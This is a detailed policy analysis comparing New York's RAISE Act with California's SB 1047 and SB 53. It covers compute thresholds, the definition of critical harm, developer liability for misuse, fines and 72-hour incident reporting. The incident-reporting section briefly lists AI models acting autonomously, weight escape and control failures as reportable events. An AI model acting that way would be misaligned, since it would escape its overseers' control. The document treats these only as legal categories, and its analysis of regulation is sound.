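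Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, that it selected models by size and cost, applies almost equally to New York's bill. The AI Alliance repeated it, calling the number of operations "a bad proxy for actual risk" and pointing out that smaller, more efficient models already competed with the largest ones. In a May 2025 letter published by the R Street Institute (2025), Chamber of Progress, the start-up group Engine and other associations asked legislators to target specific misuse of AI instead of general-purpose models.

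The best case for a compute threshold is that the alternatives are harder to use. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) make this case in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, written for the expert group Newsom had set up. They accept that a model's capabilities track risk more closely than compute does, but argue that capabilities are difficult to define and measure, while compute is clear and hard to disguise. They recommend compute as a first filter, ideally combined with capability tests.

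Roughly speaking, New York's bill uses size to determine which developers must check for danger, and the results of those checks to determine whether they may release the model. The developer of a very large but harmless model would have to do some paperwork. The claim that the bill regulates size instead of risk is therefore wrong about what it requires of large developers.

The criticism that the RAISE Act regulated size instead of risk is accurate for smaller developers. A specialized biology model trained for a few million dollars would be exempt however dangerous it was, which is the problem Newsom had warned about. Only the distillation rule considers capability as well as size, and this improves on SB 1047. But the rule covers only copies of very large models, made by companies that have spent $100 million.

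The RAISE Act made the problem worse by not providing for updates to its thresholds. Weil and colleagues call updating "perhaps the most important element" of an AI policy, because better training methods will let dangerous models fall below any fixed threshold. They mistakenly say that the final SB 1047 provided only for inflation updates, when the enrolled bill also required yearly revisions of the compute thresholds. New York's dollar floor would even raise the amount of compute needed for coverage as computing got cheaper. If computing became half as expensive, a model that once just met both the compute and cost tests would need twice as many operations to cost $100 million, at a time when developers could do more with each operation. Newsom's complaint about rigidity therefore applies more strongly to New York's bill than to California's.

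Newsom's position had shifted by then. On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto, he signed SB 53, a California law on transparency in frontier AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that SB 53 too sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. It has no distillation rule, and most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is a worse guide to danger than compute, since a lab with no customers can still train a powerful model, but the revenue threshold spares start-ups like Safe Superintelligence.

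After Newsom signed SB 53, which uses a compute threshold, opponents could hardly cite his veto of SB 1047 as proof that such a threshold was unacceptable in itself. He could still consistently have objected to New York's bill, which attached a ban on deployment to the same threshold. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report information, and a crude threshold does less damage when the duties it triggers are light.

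## Did it make developers liable for other people's misuse, under vague rules and heavy fines?

The safeguards and the deployment ban in the June 2025 bill both cover only "critical harm", so the definition of that term largely determines how much of other people's misuse a developer must guard against.

### Which disasters counted

Under the New York State Senate's final text, a disaster counts as a critical harm only if it kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or does at least $1 billion in damage. A large developer must also have caused it, or "materially enabled" it, by using, storing or releasing a frontier model. The disaster must come about in one of two ways. Either someone makes or uses a weapon of mass destruction (nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical), or a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention" does something that would be a crime if a person did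 it intentionally, recklessly or with gross negligence.

SB 1047 set the damage threshold at $500 million, half of New York's, and covered more kinds of disaster. The California Legislature's text included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, even if the model only supplied precise instructions, and a catch-all for "other grave harms" of comparable severity, neither of which is in New York's bill. If a gang used a model to plan an attack on a power grid and did $3 billion in damage, SB 1047 would have counted that as a critical harm, but New York's bill would not, as long as people directed the attack. The New York State Senate's A print had used the phrase "limited human intervention", so the change to "no meaningful" on 9 June widened the gap between the two bills. The gap is surprising because Bores himself listed "crippling cyberattacks" among the dangers that AI labs acknowledge.

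New York's definition is broader in one respect, because its weapons clause counts property damage, while SB 1047's counts only mass casualties. A radiological bomb that made a business district unusable without hurting many people would meet New York's definition, but could have met California's only through its catch-all clause.

In the Assembly debate, Jacob Blumencranz asked about a plane crash that killed 87 people, which would fall short of the threshold. Bores answered that ordinary law already handles liability after the fact, and that the threshold was meant to identify the extreme cases developers must plan for.

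SB 1047 also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, counts this among the changes that answered complaints about vagueness. New York's bill has no such exclusion. The omission probably matters less than it seems, since it would be hard to show that a model "materially enabled" a mass killing by repeating a textbook. But a New York developer would have had to argue that point without an explicit exclusion like California's to cite.

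### When someone else does the damage

New York's bill has a clause on harm by an "intervening human actor", meaning a person whose own act comes between the developer's conduct and the disaster. Such harm doesn't count against the developer unless three conditions all hold:

1. The developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm.
2. The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
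3. A different design, better security or a safety protocol could reasonably have prevented or reduced it.

Suppose a terrorist group tricked a model into helping it make a pathogen that killed 500 people. The model was a substantial factor if it solved problems the group could not solve alone. The harm was preventable if, for example, a filter that other labs already used would have blocked the answers. Foreseeability is harder to judge, because every large lab knows that someone may try this, but few would call it a probable result of any particular release.

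If a court took "probable" to mean more likely than not, the clause would excuse developers from almost all misuse. The deployment ban would then do little about bioweapons, the danger Bores stressed most in the debate. Courts often read "probable consequence" more loosely, so this outcome isn't certain. Either way, the clause protects developers more than anything in SB 1047, whose test was only whether the model had caused or materially enabled the harm, subject to a few exclusions. It also protects them more than the New York State Senate's March print, under which it was enough that the developer had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely".

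On 17 June, five days after the vote, NetChoice asked Hochul to veto the bill. Its policy director, Hedger (2025), wrote in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* that the bill placed the burden on developers for "unforeseen, creative misuses by bad actors". This is wrong if "unforeseen" means that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the misuse, because the bill's clause on intervening actors excludes such cases. A developer could still be responsible for a misuse that it should have foreseen but didn't. Hedger next complains that developers must predict "reasonably foreseeable" misuses. The bill uses that phrase only in the clause on intervening actors, so he was presenting a limit on liability as a source of it.

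The argument had been stronger in May, when the bill still had its looser March wording. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025) reports that NetChoice was one of the groups that signed a joint letter to legislators on 12 May. The letter, which the R Street Institute published, compared the bill to holding a car manufacturer responsible for every accident on the road. By June, Hedger's version of the comparison, about a driver who speeds, no longer fitted. Car makers aren't liable for speeding, but American courts do hold them responsible for some foreseeable crashes that a safer design would have made less deadly, and New York's clause works in much the same way.

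Critics also had a sound objection to a provision in SB 1047 and the earlier New York prints that voided contracts shifting a developer's liability to its users. In a letter of 3 June, CCIA (2025), a trade association of computer and communications firms, pointed out that open-source licenses routinely contain such terms because developers can't control what users do. The B print dropped the provision six days later and added a sentence allowing a developer to argue that another person or factor was responsible. Yet on 17 June, CCIA (2025) still said in a press release that the bill would eliminate the legal protections developers use to manage this risk, and the National Law Review repeated the claim.

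### What is an unreasonable risk?

The deployment ban is nearly the same in both bills. SB 1047 barred a developer from using or releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. New York's bill bars deployment that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Neither bill specifies how large a risk is unreasonable, so anyone who thought SB 1047 too vague on this point could fairly say the same of New York's bill.

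Frazier (2025) explained in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* that a lab has to decide before release whether a model is too dangerous, although the model may have abilities nobody has noticed and may interact unpredictably with other systems. Researchers have not agreed on which precautions are adequate, so state judges with little technical training would be the first to decide, and later courts might feel bound by their mistakes. He expected labs to respond with ever longer test reports that did little for safety. This objection still applied after the B print, which appeared within days of his writing and meant that his objection to the bill's audits no longer applied.

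Salib replied that all laws contain some vague terms. A precise rule works well when legislators know which precaution is best, but when nobody knows yet, a broad standard lets companies choose their own precautions and change them as they learn. Reasonableness is also among the most familiar ideas in American law, and courts apply it every day to drivers, doctors and manufacturers.

That answers the claim that nobody could comply with such a standard, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. Courts know roughly what a reasonable driver does because they have decided many thousands of driving cases, but they have decided hardly any about releasing a frontier model. New York's bill is vaguer than SB 1047 on this point because it gives courts no factors to weigh, while SB 1047 gave them four.

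Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the attorney general would decide what counts as an unreasonable risk. A court would decide that, although the attorney general would choose whom to sue. The article also predicted that state agencies would refine the standard through rulemaking, which the June 2025 bill does not provide for, and misstated the threshold for critical harm as 100 million people hurt instead of 100.

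Hedger also objected on constitutional grounds, arguing that requiring companies to describe how they would reduce the risk of critical harm compels them to speak. He cited a 2024 ruling against a California law on websites by the federal appeals court for the western states. That ruling doesn't bind courts in New York. If the argument is right, it would have applied equally to SB 1047, which also required companies to publish a protocol.

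### Fines, damages and court orders

Under SB 1047, California's attorney general could have asked a court for fines, an order to stop a violation, damages, punitive damages, legal fees and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". Under New York's bill, the attorney general can seek only fines and court orders. The bill also states that private parties cannot sue under it. Victims of a disaster could still sue under ordinary law, which the bill does not change, and might cite a breach of the act as evidence of carelessness.

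*The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) includes New York's bill among those that dropped SB 1047's liability for developers. This is right about damages, since a developer that took every required precaution would owe nothing under the act even if someone used its model to kill thousands of people. The paper also notes that New York's bill was the only one of the three main state bills on frontier AI in summer 2025 that restricted deployment.

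SB 1047's maximum fines rose with the cost of the computing used to train the model. The RAISE Act set fixed maximums, replacing the percentage-based ones in an earlier version of the bill.

| Training compute cost | SB 1047, first violation | SB 1047, later violations | June 2025 bill, first violation | June 2025 bill, later violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million | $10 million | $30 million |
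| $500 million | $50 million | $150 million | $10 million | $30 million |

The two bills' maximum fines are the same for a model at the threshold but differ above it. For a $500 million model, New York's maximums are 2 and 6 percent of the training cost. Frazier worried that the richest labs would treat such fines as a cost of doing business, while a smaller lab might not survive one. Mowshowitz noted in *RTFB the RAISE Act* that the fines would not grow even if an incident cost billions, and presumed that after a real catastrophe a company would have bigger problems than the fines. All these figures are maximums, although Salib describes New York's as a range of $10 million to $30 million. Neither bill caps the total fines for a developer that commits many violations.

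New York's bill is harsher than SB 1047 in one way, because it allows fines for any breach of the developer's duties. Apart from breaches of its whistleblower rules, SB 1047 allowed fines on developers only for violations that did harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a lab had reported a break-in on the fifth day instead of the third, and the delay had endangered nobody, New York could have sought up to $10 million, while California could have obtained a court order but no fine. The complaint about penalties before any harm therefore applies more to New York's bill than to the version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed. Mowshowitz regards this as an advantage, because the state could act against a badly inadequate protocol before anyone got hurt.

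### Reporting incidents within 72 hours

Both bills give a developer 72 hours to report a safety incident, counted from when it learns of the incident or has good reason to believe that one has happened. They list almost the same four categories:

- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request
- theft, leak or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them
- critical failure of the controls on a model
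- unauthorized use of a model

SB 1047 counted unauthorized use as an incident only if its purpose or effect was to bring about a critical harm. New York's bill lists "unauthorized use" without that condition, but it requires an incident in any of the four categories to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A student borrowing a friend's password to write an essay would therefore not count, even though the use is unauthorized.

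New York's evidence requirement is a little broader than California's, which covered incidents that "demonstrably" increased the risk. If a tester finds that a simple trick defeats a model's safeguards against weapons questions, the discovery may not make the model more dangerous, but it is evidence that the danger is greater than the developer had thought. New York's bill also adds any known critical harm to the list and requires the report to go to two state offices instead of one.

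The incident report can be short. It needs the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a plain description. Mowshowitz wrote a two-sentence sample.

### Jack Clark's objections and Bores's replies

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticized the bill on X after it passed. His criticism mattered because Anthropic generally supported regulation and had helped shape SB 1047's final amendments. He made four objections, and Bores answered him publicly.

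**Unclear definitions.** Reason Foundation quotes Clark as calling the bill "overly broad/unclear in some of its key definitions". He singled out only the definition of a safety incident. Bores called parts of Clark's thread misleading but concentrated on its other three points. Clark had some grounds for criticizing the definitions, because much depends on the words "unreasonable" and "appropriate".

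**No chance to correct mistakes.** Clark said it was unclear whether a lab would get to fix a deficient safety plan before the state took action. The bill gives no such right, and neither did SB 1047. Bores replied that if labs had a right to correct violations, enforcement by the attorney general would be "effectively toothless" and might be uneven. His argument is persuasive for releases, since a company that has published a dangerous model's weights cannot take them back. It is less persuasive for paperwork, because a 30-day grace period for a missing page in a protocol would have done the public very little harm.

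Clark thought the bill defined safety incidents so broadly, and set so short a deadline for reporting them, that labs would report too much and lose sight of the serious problems. Bores answered that financial firms already have to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and that the bill asks only for a short initial report. That answers the objection to the deadline. Clark's objection to the definition left out the bill's requirement of evidence of increased risk, which excludes most trivial cases. Some over-reporting was still likely, because a lab unsure whether an incident qualifies would probably report it when a report takes minutes and failing to report it could cost $10 million.

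Clark said that "minor, technical violations" could lead to multi-million-dollar fines, and that this was a real risk to smaller companies. Bores called this scaremongering, because courts usually keep maximum fines for severe violations and the bill applied only to companies spending over $100 million. Clark was right that the bill allowed such fines, but courts would probably not have imposed them for minor violations, as Bores argued. Bores could have added that the B print required courts to set fines according to the "severity of the violation". Clark was wrong about the risk to smaller companies, because a company that spends over $100 million is not what most people would call a smaller company.

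Neither Clark's posts nor Hedger's letter mentions SB 1047. Much of what they say resembles the 2024 letters, but Clark and Hedger were arguing that New York's bill was bad, not that it copied California's. Clark wanted state bills to stick to transparency, which would have ruled out the deployment ban in both bills.

### What the replacement removed

Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature will then amend it. The amending bill followed on 6 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. It repeals the whole article that the June 2025 bill had created and replaces it with a new one (New York State Senate).

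The new article drops the deployment ban and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, although SB 53 allows 15 days. As the New York State Senate's text shows, it also excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere, a protection for developers that SB 1047 had contained but the June 2025 bill had not.

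Hochul largely wanted to match California, which would have meant dropping the ban however well or badly New York had drafted it, so the removals were not necessarily an admission that critics had been right. Sources told Transformer that her proposed changes went further than Tech:NYC, the state's technology lobby, had asked, and that the group preferred some of the original wording to SB 53's. Clark had attacked both the fines and the 72-hour deadline. Hochul and the legislature cut the fines by nine-tenths and kept the deadline, but this reflects what each side could get in a negotiation and doesn't show whether either provision was a good idea.
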